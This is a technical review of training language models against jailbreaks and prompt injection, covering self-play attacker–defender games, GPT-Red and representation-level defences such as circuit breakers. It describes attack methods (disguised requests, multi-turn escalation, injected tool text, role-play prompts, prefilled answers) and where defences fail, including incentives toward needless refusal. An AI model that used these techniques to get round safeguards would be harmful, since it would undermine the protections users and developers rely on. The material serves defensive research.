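One language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. This saves memory because the researchers train and store only one model. They also want the model to find its own blind spots, and a separate attacker model might have different ones.

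The attacker starts each game from a seed, a plain request from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the rest are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The attacker has to disguise a harmful request while keeping its aim, or make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it innocent. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. Half the seeds of each kind also go to the defender unchanged, so that it keeps practising on plain requests.

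The attacker reasons in writing before it produces a prompt, and the defender does the same before it answers. Neither sees the other's reasoning, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it, and the defender can work out a request's purpose without showing the attacker how.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, judges whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains h points for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and otherwise loses f. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's total.

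| Attacker's prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | h − f | f − h |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −h − f | h + f |
| Harmless | Harmless help | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f | f − h |
| Harmless | Harmful help | f − h | h − f |

The attacker can therefore benefit from a needless refusal. If h and f are both 1, the attacker gets 0 when the defender refuses a harmless prompt and −2 when the defender answers it properly.

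The rewards for harmful prompts can favour flat refusals over safe alternatives, as can the reward for DECLINE in TRACE-Reasoning. If the defender withholds the dangerous part and offers safe information, it loses f when WildGuard does not count the response as a refusal.

Two further rewards don't depend on who wins. Both players gain a little for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format. The attacker also gains if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses if the label changes. This stops the attacker from drifting away from the seed's intent, but it also restricts the attacks, because a rewritten harmful request must still look harmful to a classifier that reads it on its own. The first message of a multi-turn attack usually looks harmless when read that way.

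### One game with a harmful seed and one with a harmless seed

Liu and colleagues' example of a harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files. Suppose the attacker rewrites it as a longer request in which the program seems to be part of a legitimate job, and WildGuard still labels it harmful. The attacker then keeps the reward for staying faithful to the seed. The defender sees only the rewritten text. With h and f both at 1, a refusal earns the defender 2 points and costs the attacker 2. If the defender writes the program, it loses 2 points and the attacker gains 2, so training makes this kind of disguise more likely in the attacker's role and this kind of answer less likely in the defender's.

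The matching harmless seed asks for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the request so that it sounds like a break-in, although the files are still public. If the defender helps, it gets 2 and the attacker gets −2. If the defender refuses, both get 0. Because the attacker scores higher when the defender refuses, it learns to write harmless prompts that sound alarming whenever the defender refuses too readily.

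Both models' rewards depend on WildGuard's labels. If the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it harmless, the defender loses points for refusing it. The attacker also loses points because the label no longer matches the seed's, but the defender has still been trained away from a correct refusal.

### How one model learns from opposite rewards

Each token that a player writes gets a value based on the reward R for the whole game, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

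Aₜ = R − β · Σ log( π(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π₀(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ), summed over i = t, …, T

Liu and colleagues then subtract the average of these values and divide by their standard deviation, separately for each role. They found this separation critical for good performance. If the attacker wins nearly every game in a batch, a shared average would make almost every attack look good and almost every defence look bad. Separate averages compare attacks only with other attacks and defences only with other defences, so the defender still learns from the least bad of its answers.

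Training on the game alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mix in SFT on 30,000 responses that the original model wrote to ordinary prompts. With this addition, the win rate was 38.1%.

The method needs little enough compute for a university laboratory to run it. The researchers stopped training after 200 steps, and a typical run took two to four hours on four GPUs.

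### A guarantee at equilibrium, and its proof

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If the attacker and the defender reach one, the theorem states, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model. The theorem assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1, that a safe answer scores at least 0, and that a bare refusal is always safe. Write V(A, D) for the average score when A plays D, and (A\*, D\*) for the equilibrium. The proof assumes that the theorem is false and derives a contradiction:

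1. Suppose D\* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀. An attacker who always sent x₀ would bring the average score down to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by switching to that strategy, so the score is already that low: V(A\*, D\*) ≤ −1.
3. A defender who refused everything would score at least 0 against A\*.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to blanket refusal. This contradicts the definition of equilibrium, so there is no such prompt x₀.

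The result covers any prompt the attacker could send, even if it never does. Training on a fixed set of attacks provides no comparable coverage, which Liu and colleagues take as a reason for both the attacker and the defender to keep learning.

The proof is short and correct for the game it describes, but that game is some distance from the one they train on. It treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their answers. Suppose that the defender answers x₀ unsafely with probability q, and that its safe answers to x₀ score s on average. The same reasoning now shows only that the average score on x₀ is not negative:

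(1 − q) · s − q ≥ 0, which means q ≤ s / (1 + s)

If safe answers score 1, the defender can be unsafe half the time at equilibrium on a prompt the attacker never sends. The full guarantee still holds when refusal is the only safe answer and scores exactly 0, because q must then also be 0.

Step 3 also has a gap. Under the training rewards, refusing a harmless prompt earns h − f, which is negative if f is larger than h. To connect the theorem with their training, Liu and colleagues reinterpret the extra rewards as limits on each player's strategies. One of these limits forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged, but the defender in step 3 refuses everything, which breaks this limit. A defender that refuses only the prompts the judge classifies as harmful, and gives safe help with the rest, would repair the proof. Such a defender exists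 in theory, but whether training can produce it is the practical problem that self-play is supposed to solve.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem applies even less directly to training when the attacker and defender share weights. An equilibrium is defined by considering a change in one player's strategy while the other's stays the same, but an update to a shared model changes both. After training, their 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 37% of the disguised requests in one test, so it was far from the equilibrium the theorem describes.

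The guarantee also depends on how well the reward model detects harm. If the reward model overlooks some kind of harmful content, the defender can provide it at equilibrium without losing reward.

The biggest limitation for persistent attacks is that each game consists of one prompt and one answer. The trajectory risk R(T) sums the chance of an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation, but this kind of self-play trains only against the first term. The later terms depend on histories that contain the model's own replies, and a one-turn game never produces such histories.

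### Self-play compared with a fixed set of prompts

To test whether the attacker helps, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, again adding SFT. Their clearest results come from the disguised, single-message harmful requests in WildJailbreak, which they used only for testing.

| Model | ASR before training | Fixed prompts + SFT | Self-play + SFT |
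|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |

Self-play did better on all four models, but training on fixed prompts already accounted for most of the improvement. On Llama, self-play lowered the ASR by less than five points more than fixed prompts did. Self-play didn't help the 14-billion-parameter model on DAN, a set of prompts that tell a model to act as a character without restrictions. Its ASR there was 10.4% with fixed prompts and 10.6% with self-play.

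The comparison also rather favours self-play. Liu and colleagues describe all 26,000 training prompts as plain requests, so the defender with the fixed set seems to have trained on no disguised ones, although WildJailbreak contains many. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples and, without the SFT, took 44–48% longer. The results show that training on disguised requests helps. A control with an attacker that writes disguises but never improves would better test whether the attacker has to keep learning.

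The hidden reasoning is not clearly necessary for every model either. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play without reasoning or supervised fine-tuning had a lower attack success rate (30.8%) than the full recipe and nearly the same AlpacaEval 2 score (37.7%). The reasoning mattered more on Llama, where the version without it refused far more harmless requests.

WildGuard supplied the training rewards and scored this test, so the defender might have learnt to exploit its mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked by training Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scoring it with WildGuard. The ASR was 44.1%, compared with 48.9% when WildGuard was used for both. If the gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, replacing it in training should have raised the ASR.

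### AdvGame: dropping the zero-sum assumption

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, agree that attacker and defender should learn together, but they object to Self-RedTeam's zero-sum game and to its use of shared weights for the two players.

In their game, the defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. They argue against making the game zero-sum because an attacker that gets the opposite of the defender's reward can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. This is easier than getting harmful help, and a defender that trains against such attacks learns little about resisting real ones.

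AdvGame, their method, instead gives the attacker the goal that the defender would have for the other kind of seed.

| Seed | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal if zero-sum | Attacker's goal in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A good deflection | Anything but a good deflection | A helpful answer |
| Harmless | A helpful answer | Anything but a helpful answer | A deflection |

Now gibberish wins the attacker nothing. To succeed, it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

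Self-RedTeam is less exposed to this problem than Paulus and colleagues suggest, because its attacker has an incentive to elicit gibberish only with harmful prompts. If the judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker loses the full h + f when the prompt is harmless. When the prompt is harmful, it gets f − h, which is more than it gets for a refusal but less than it gets for harmful help.

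The case for separate weights is stronger. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is an unsafe defender. Sharing weights can also spread the defender's caution to the attacker, as Liu and colleagues found in their own system. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 25% of the requests to rewrite a seed, whereas the Qwen models almost never did. They reply that the defender still improved, which is the method's purpose. Paulus and colleagues avoid the problem by using a version of Llama without its safety training as the attacker.

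#### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

AdvGame also changes the judge's task. A language model is often unreliable when it has to give a single answer a score, but better at choosing between two answers. One game therefore works like this:

1. The attacker rewrites a seed in two different ways.
2. The defender answers each version twice.
3. For each version, the judge chooses the better of the two answers by the defender's standard. The two answers become a DPO pair for the defender.
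4. The judge compares the two rewrites by looking at the defender's better answer to each. The rewrites become a DPO pair for the attacker. A rewrite that has lost the seed's original meaning loses automatically to one that has kept it.
5. Both models update.

The prompts and answers come from a running average of each model's recent versions, because training on the very latest version was less stable.

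Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a single equilibrium if training can set the probability of every possible text freely, but the equilibrium doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. Their derivation also implies that the best defender in this idealized setting doesn't depend on the attacker, because it has the best answer to each prompt. A real model can't be trained on every prompt, so the attacker's role is to direct training towards the ones the model still gets wrong.

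#### Which changes helped

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak's plain requests and removed parts of the method one at a time. The figures below are attack success rates (ASRs) on fixed sets of single disguised prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, so the figures can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
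| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

The version with an untrained attacker, which learnt only to write in the required format, provides the control that Liu and colleagues' comparison lacked. Its defender did almost as well on HarmBench as the one trained against a learning attacker, but had about twice the ASR on WildJailbreak. So a learning attacker helps, though the judge's method and the running average made a bigger difference on all three tests.

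The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate weights and non-zero-sum rewards. Its ASR was much lower than Self-RedTeam's on WildJailbreak but only slightly lower on the other two tests. The main ablations do not include a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so the gibberish argument is plausible but has little direct evidence.

AdvGame also resisted PAIR, a program that revises its prompt after each failure, better than Self-RedTeam did. PAIR had an ASR of 45.0% on the original Qwen model, 37.2% on Self-RedTeam and 7.2% on AdvGame. GCG, which searches for unreadable strings of characters, did slightly better against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in natural language and propose other filters for unreadable ones.

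Other researchers have used different kinds of attackers and defenders. Liu and colleagues mention DuoGuard, which trains an attack generator against a separate safety classifier, and earlier work on multi-turn games between separate attacker and defender agents. In both AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a single message, so neither method trains the defender on an escalating conversation.

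### GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a production model

The attackers and defenders in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame had at most 14 billion parameters. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that Wallace and colleagues trained from GPT-5.5. They describe its training run as the largest documented one devoted to safety. It used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

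GPT-Red is mainly about prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, such as a web page or an email, to make the model disobey its user or developer. This differs from persuading a model to answer a harmful request, because the user usually wants something harmless and a third party tries to interfere. Wallace and colleagues built most of their training tasks from ordinary work for AI agents, such as browsing or writing code, and let the attacker alter a small part of what the agent reads.

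#### The training loop

Each iteration has seven steps:

1. The training program selects a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender model.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text, usually in the result of a tool such as a web search, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak a password. The attacker also gets some information about the task, for example the user's last message.
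3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks determine whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program calculates the rewards. In most tasks it checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the original work.
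7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards in step 6 are usually not exact opposites, so most of these games are not zero-sum. A defender that stops working whenever it sees something suspicious resists the attack but doesn't complete its original task. The task therefore discourages excessive caution, as the harmless seeds do in Self-RedTeam.

Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders at once, including OpenAI's earlier models. When they used only one defender, the attacker often ended up using just a few strategies.

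#### The attacker's query tool

Step 3 makes GPT-Red much more adaptive than the attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, which write a prompt without first seeing how the defender responds. GPT-Red keeps a draft in a file and sends it to the defender through a tool, which returns the defender's response and often also feedback from judges and the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again, or write code to produce many variants. In some tasks, the tool also lets GPT-Red build an attack over several turns of conversation.

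To measure the value of this feedback, Wallace and colleagues gave the same untrained attacker a fixed number of queries, which it used either consecutively, learning from each response, or as independent attempts. Consecutive queries produced a higher attack success rate (ASR), and the difference was especially clear with large numbers of queries. Training a defender only against independent attempts therefore leaves out the more dangerous kind of persistent attack.

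They also compared three attackers as training partners for a smaller GPT-5-series model: an untrained one, an untrained one with the query tool, and one that learnt through self-play. The defender that trained with the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most resistant to direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. This agrees with the AdvGame result and comes from a stronger defender. But a program can check the outcome of many of these tasks, such as whether the model revealed a secret number. Whether a long answer about chemistry is harmful is much easier to get wrong.

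#### Rewards for refusal tasks

A smaller part of GPT-Red's training concerns refusals. In these tasks, the attacker tries to steer a user's conversation towards help that OpenAI's policy forbids. Some attacks take one turn, and others develop over several turns before the final harmful request.

The judge scores the defender's answer using a rubric, a list of criteria for how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Unlike WildGuard's yes-or-no label for harm, a graded score can reward the attacker for partial progress. It can also penalise the defender more for a detailed harmful answer than for a vague one. The rubric does not penalise needless refusals, so the other training tasks have to prevent them.

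Two filters remove attacks that would earn a high score without being useful. The first rejects a prompt that already contains the harmful content and asks only for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing substantially new. The second rejects conversations unlike anything a real user might write. It could also exclude strange attacks that work. That is reasonable when the aim is to prepare a model for ordinary misuse, but it gives the model less practice against unusual attacks.

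#### Use in GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's own summary, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker had finished training when OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the summary.

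GPT-5.6 therefore trained on attacks from a finished attacker and took no part in training GPT-Red. This stage resembles training on recorded attacks, though the attacks come from a far stronger source. GPT-Red and its training defenders had adapted to each other earlier, and this mutual adaptation continues from one release to the next as OpenAI trains new attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that users cannot use its attacking skills, which fits Paulus and colleagues' objection to shared weights.

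GPT-5.6 became much more resistant to prompt injection, including some kinds of attack Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. This is good evidence that self-play can improve a leading model, but weaker evidence that it can make refusals last through a conversation. Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on content-policy jailbreaks, their term for attempts to get help that the model should refuse. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, also described GPT-Red as weak at attacks that take several exchanges.

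### What changed with GPT-6

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra more reliable at refusing forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes the attacker models that generated some of the training attacks from the attackers that OpenAI reserved for jailbreak testing. The tests include multi-turn conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies, and Astra resisted these better than earlier models did. OpenAI evidently now treats multi-turn refusal as something to measure and improve, and it included a multi-turn jailbreak evaluation again in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

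It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from self-play. OpenAI says in its discussion of prompt injection that Astra's training extends the GPT-Red approach. But in its discussion of jailbreaks, it doesn't explain the new techniques or say whether the training attacks took place over several turns.

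## The case for suppressing harmful answers whatever conversation leads to them

Training on attacks, whether recorded or produced in self-play, prepares a model for particular ways of asking. Attackers can always find new ones, but the answers they want vary much less. Instructions for making a given weapon contain roughly the same materials and steps whether the user asked openly, put the request in a story or sent twenty friendly messages first. Some researchers therefore train the model against producing harmful answers, however the user asks for them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that developers don't have to find every input that could produce a harmful output, as long as their training covers "a well defined set of such outputs".

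Zou and colleagues also think that refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge accessible. It trains the model to start its response with a refusal, but an attacker who gets past that refusal can still obtain the harmful answer.

### How much harmful answers have in common

The simplest way to train against an answer is to keep only the half of the DPO formula that concerns the worse answer:

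−log σ( −β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

This quantity falls as the harmful answer y⁻ becomes less probable than it was under the original model. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined this suppression loss with SFT on refusals and on ordinary conversations. They trained on 100 harmful questions, without the disguises attackers use, and tested on 100 different ones. When they put ten hand-written disguises around the test questions, the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 67.8% without the extra safety training, 54.3% after SFT on refusals, and 0.8% after adding the suppression loss.

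This is partly because harmful answers share steps and phrases. For example, the answers to several quite different criminal requests include using false identification. The effect also extended to words that were not in the training answers. In the answer to one new question, the probability of "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

Zhang and colleagues found another reason by examining a language model's representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Different disguises moved the representation of the same question to different places, so a model that had learnt to recognize the plain question could miss the disguised one. The harmful answers, though, clustered together, apart from harmless answers. However, the researchers computed the answers' representations without a question before them, so their result doesn't show that a harmful answer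 keeps the same representation after a long conversation.

Some harmful requests also have no typical answer. Suppression worked less well against requests for misleading political articles, which people can write in many different ways. It also had trouble with implicit harms, such as a biased sorting of people's profiles, and with information that is dangerous only for some purposes. Splitting a harmful answer across several replies causes a similar problem, because each reply may contain only a harmless-looking part that doesn't resemble the harmful answers in the training data.

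### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues published in June 2024, changes the representations a model forms while producing a harmful answer so that later layers can no longer use them to continue the answer.

The method needs one set of texts containing harmful answers and another that the model should process as before. The second set is mainly ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses well, examples of its refusals. A safety-trained model seldom answers a harmful request, so it is hard to produce the internal representations that accompany a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the request and keeping only the answer, so that the model learns to react to the answer rather than to the request.

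Let R(x) be the representation of a text x in the model during training, and R₀(x) its representation in a frozen copy of the original. The losses for the two sets are

L_break = max( 0, cos( R(x), R₀(x) ) ), for a harmful answer x

L_retain = ‖ R(x) − R₀(x) ‖, for a text x that the model should process as before

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At an angle of 60 degrees L_break is 0.5, and from 90 degrees on it is zero, so training stops pushing once the new representation has nothing in common with the old one. L_retain is the distance between the two representations. At step t of T, the total loss is

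L = α · [ (1 − t/2T) · L_break + (t/2T) · L_retain ]

where α is a constant. Training starts with the harmful answers alone and ends with equal weight on both sets.

After this training, a model that starts on a harmful answer tends to become incoherent or refuse. In one test, Zou and colleagues wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model. Its representations turned away from their original directions while it was still processing this opening, before it had generated a word. The average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack not used in training, and the model's MT-Bench score hardly changed. However, models trained on one category of harm were less resistant to requests in other categories, particularly when the training category was narrow.

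Zou and colleagues restrict their claims to single-turn conversations, and Scale AI's human testers soon showed why that limit matters. They broke circuit breaking (labelled RR in their results) on more than half of the tasks, and did the same to CYGNET, which combines circuit breaking with other controls on representations. Schwinn (2024) also argued in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original tests may have overestimated circuit breaking's robustness.

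Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns make a model represent the same harmful answer as less harmful, which may explain the failures in conversation. A model that has learnt to stop answering when one kind of representation appears may not stop if the conversation has produced a different kind.

### Latent adversarial training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, July 2024) describes a different method. It trains the model to refuse while an optimizer alters the model's internal representations directly, without writing any text. The optimizer searches for the changes that best produce a harmful answer. "Latent" in the title refers to these representations.

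Treat the model as two functions in sequence. The early layers f turn a request x into representations, and the later layers g turn these into an answer. The attacker adds a disturbance δ in between. For a loss ℓ that is low when an answer is likely, the attacker and the model solve

attacker: min over δ of ℓ( g( f(x) + δ ), y⁻ ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ b

model: min over the weights of ℓ( g( f(x) + δ ), y⁺ )

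where y⁻ is the harmful answer, y⁺ the refusal, and b a limit on the size of the disturbance. The attacker finds δ by taking small steps that make y⁻ more likely, shrinking δ whenever it exceeds the limit. The model then takes a training step towards refusing under that disturbance. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four of the 32 layers at once, and only at the positions of the request.

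Earlier versions of the method only pushed the model away from the right answer. This attacker pushes it toward a specific harmful answer. The change gave much better protection against some attacks and about the same protection against others.

The disturbance stands in for every text that would put the model into a similar internal state, so nobody has to find those texts. This also saves computation. Training took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, whereas R2D2, an earlier defence that searched for strings of attack text, took more than 6,500 times as much. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that write the start of the answer for the model succeeded 48.8% of the time originally, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% with the new method. Sheshadri and colleagues also included attacks on the model's input layer in this training, so the 6.8% figure overstates what disturbing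 the deeper layers achieved alone.

The disturbances may not resemble what a conversation does to a model, because they stay within a fixed size that the effect of a long conversation may exceed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their own model would still give dangerous instructions to someone who presented the question as part of a history lesson, which is the sort of framing that gradual drift relies on. Scale AI tested their method under the name LAT, and human testers broke it even more often than circuit breaking.

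### X-Boundary: moving sensitive questions out of the way

In *X-Boundary*, from February 2025, Lu and colleagues tried to make suppression work for multi-turn attacks. They first trained models on harmful material from such attacks using four existing methods: SFT, DPO, circuit breaking and a suppression loss like that of Zhang and colleagues. All four lowered the ASR, but the trained models also refused many more harmless requests.

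Lu and colleagues attribute the refusal of harmless questions to the way these models represent sensitive subjects. They plotted representations from the tenth layer of Llama-3-8B in two dimensions. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what a drug does to the human body, were mixed in with harmful ones. A loss that moves the harmful representations will therefore also move the harmless ones, and the model starts to refuse the harmless questions.

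Their method, X-Boundary, adds a loss that pulls the two groups apart. The training data consist of

- an erase set of harmful answers, some from the original circuit-breaking data and some from the pairs that Lu and colleagues built from SafeMTData for DPO;
- a separate set that pairs refusals with good answers to sensitive but harmless questions, 500 of them for Llama-3-8B;
- a retain set of ordinary conversations, the same sensitive but harmless material, and refusals that the model wrote itself.

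Each set has its own loss, averaged over its examples:

L_erase = max( 0, cos( R(x_harm), R₀(x_harm) ) )

L_separate = max( 0, cos( R(x_refusal), R₀(x_sensitive) ) )

L_retain = ‖ R(x) − R₀(x) ‖

L_erase and L_retain come from circuit breaking. L_separate is new, and it pushes the representations of refusals to be at right angles to those of sensitive but harmless answers. It uses no harmful answers because Lu and colleagues expect the other two losses to turn most harmful representations into something close to a refusal. Those representations would then also be at right angles to the harmless answers.

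That expectation doesn't follow from the losses alone, because L_erase is zero for any representation at right angles to the original, and the direction of a refusal is only one of a great many that qualify. The measurements give the idea some support, since with L_separate the answers to sensitive questions stayed closer to their original directions during training, and the angle between them and refusals grew. These angles are better evidence than the map, because a two-dimensional picture of thousands of dimensions can distort distances.

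The total loss is

L = α · [ (1 − t/β) · ( L_erase + L_separate ) + (t/β) · L_retain ]

For Llama-3-8B, α is 10, β is 300 and training lasts 180 steps, so the weight on erasing and separating falls from 10 to 4 while the weight on retaining rises from 0 to 6. Training first reorganizes the model's representations and then increasingly repairs the damage this causes.

X-Boundary lowered ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. Circuit breaking with the same harmful answers achieved the same reduction without X-Boundary's separate loss, but the model refused far more harmless requests.

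The same experiment gives a rough idea of how far training against harmful answers carries over to conversations. Training against only the older, single-turn harmful answers lowered the ASR to 36.5%, about half of the total improvement. The rest came from adding answers to SafeMTData's questions, which ActorAttack produced, so the model had trained on answers to the same kind of attack used in the test.

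The separate loss mattered more on reasoning models. On a version of Llama-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, ActorAttack succeeded 83.5% of the time before training, 77.5% after circuit breaking and 34.0% after X-Boundary. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models arrange their representations differently, but didn't test this.

### TRACE-Erasure: no conversations in training

In October 2026, Li and colleagues left conversations out of the safety training altogether. Their method, TRACE-Erasure, trains on 400 examples, each with one harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. It works on the probabilities of individual tokens rather than representations. One loss strengthens the refusal, another suppresses the harmful answer, and a penalty limits the side effects of both.

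#### Finding the words that matter in a refusal

SFT gives every token of a refusal the same weight. Li and colleagues give more weight to tokens that have to do with refusing, which they find by comparing the original model π₀ with a copy π_abl that has largely lost the ability to refuse. Refusal in such models depends to a large extent on a single direction in their representations, and the makers of the copy removed that direction from its weights. Each token yⱼ of the refusal gets the score

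rⱼ = log π₀(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − log π_abl(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

A high score means that the token is much more likely when the model can refuse. The scores alone would favour a word like "cannot" over the "I" before it, although the opening word helps determine where the sentence goes. Each token therefore also gets part of the credit for what follows:

Gⱼ = rⱼ + λ · Gⱼ₊₁

This is a discounted return, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Suppose λ is 0.5, "I" scores 0.6, "cannot" scores 1.0, and the remaining tokens score 0. The return is 1.0 for "cannot" and 0.6 + 0.5 · 1.0 = 1.1 for "I", so the opening word gets more weight. With λ at 0, "cannot" would get more. Li and colleagues rescale the returns within each refusal and cap them to keep any one token from dominating. The loss is then the SFT loss, with each token's loss multiplied by its weight.

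#### Suppressing the harmful answer and its alternatives

If training makes one harmful word less likely, the model may simply use another that means the same. TRACE-Erasure tries to prevent this. It selects up to ten positions in the harmful answer, those where the harmful token's probability has risen most, or fallen least, since the start of training. At each position it lists the harmful token and the ten tokens that the model currently finds most likely. It then builds a target distribution, with half the weight on the harmful token and the other half spread over the whole list in proportion to the model's own probabilities. The loss is

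−log σ( 0.5 · C − 1 )

where C is roughly the average cross-entropy between the targets and the model's predictions. C rises as the model gives the target tokens less probability, so training moves the model away from the targets.

This does not always suppress the alternatives. A step on this loss lowers a token's raw score if its weight in the target exceeds its current probability, and raises it otherwise. Let m be the total probability of the tokens on the list. An alternative with probability p has a target weight of 0.5 · p/m, which exceeds p only when m is below 0.5. If m is 90%, an alternative at 20% has a target weight of about 11%, so the step makes it more likely. The ten leading tokens often account for well over half the probability, so this can't be rare. Li and colleagues derive this condition and acknowledge that the loss does not guarantee that every alternative becomes less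 likely.

Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B also suggest that suppressing harmful answers matters less than training on refusals, which is awkward for a method meant to show the value of suppression. The attack success rate, averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, was 27.1% with the full method, 34.9% without the loss on harmful answers, and 50.4% without the loss on refusals.

#### Limiting the side effects

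Circuit breaking and X-Boundary protect a model's other abilities with a retain set, which covers only the abilities it has examples of. Li and colleagues use no such set. If L_align is the sum of the two losses above, they minimize

L_align + μ · ‖ ∇L_align ‖

where ∇L_align is the gradient, the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the model's weights, and μ is a constant. In the simplest kind of training, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. A short gradient therefore means small changes to the model, including to how it handles harmless requests. The argument is only approximate, because the optimizer they use rescales the gradient before each step.

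Minimizing the length of a gradient exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. The method instead computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once a short distance further along the gradient, and averages the two with a 90% weight on the second. Without the penalty, the average ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was even lower, at 20.9%, but accuracy fell by a further 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

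### What the theory of TRACE-Erasure guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that no loss on fixed prompts can by itself bound R(T), the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation. In their proof, the attacker opens with a message longer than any training prompt. No history in the conversation can then match a training prompt, so the loss gives no information about the model's behaviour there. The result also applies to TRACE-Erasure's own loss.

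A low loss can be misleading even on the training prompts. Suppose a harmful answer has two tokens and the original model produces the first with probability 0.5. Training lowers this to 0.01 but doesn't change the probability of the second token given the first. The whole answer is now 50 times less likely, and the difference that DPO measures has improved by at least log 50, or about 3.9. But if an attacker gets the model to produce the first token, the second is as likely as before. Suppression therefore has to work at the dangerous positions inside an answer as well as on the whole answer.

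#### When suppression carries over

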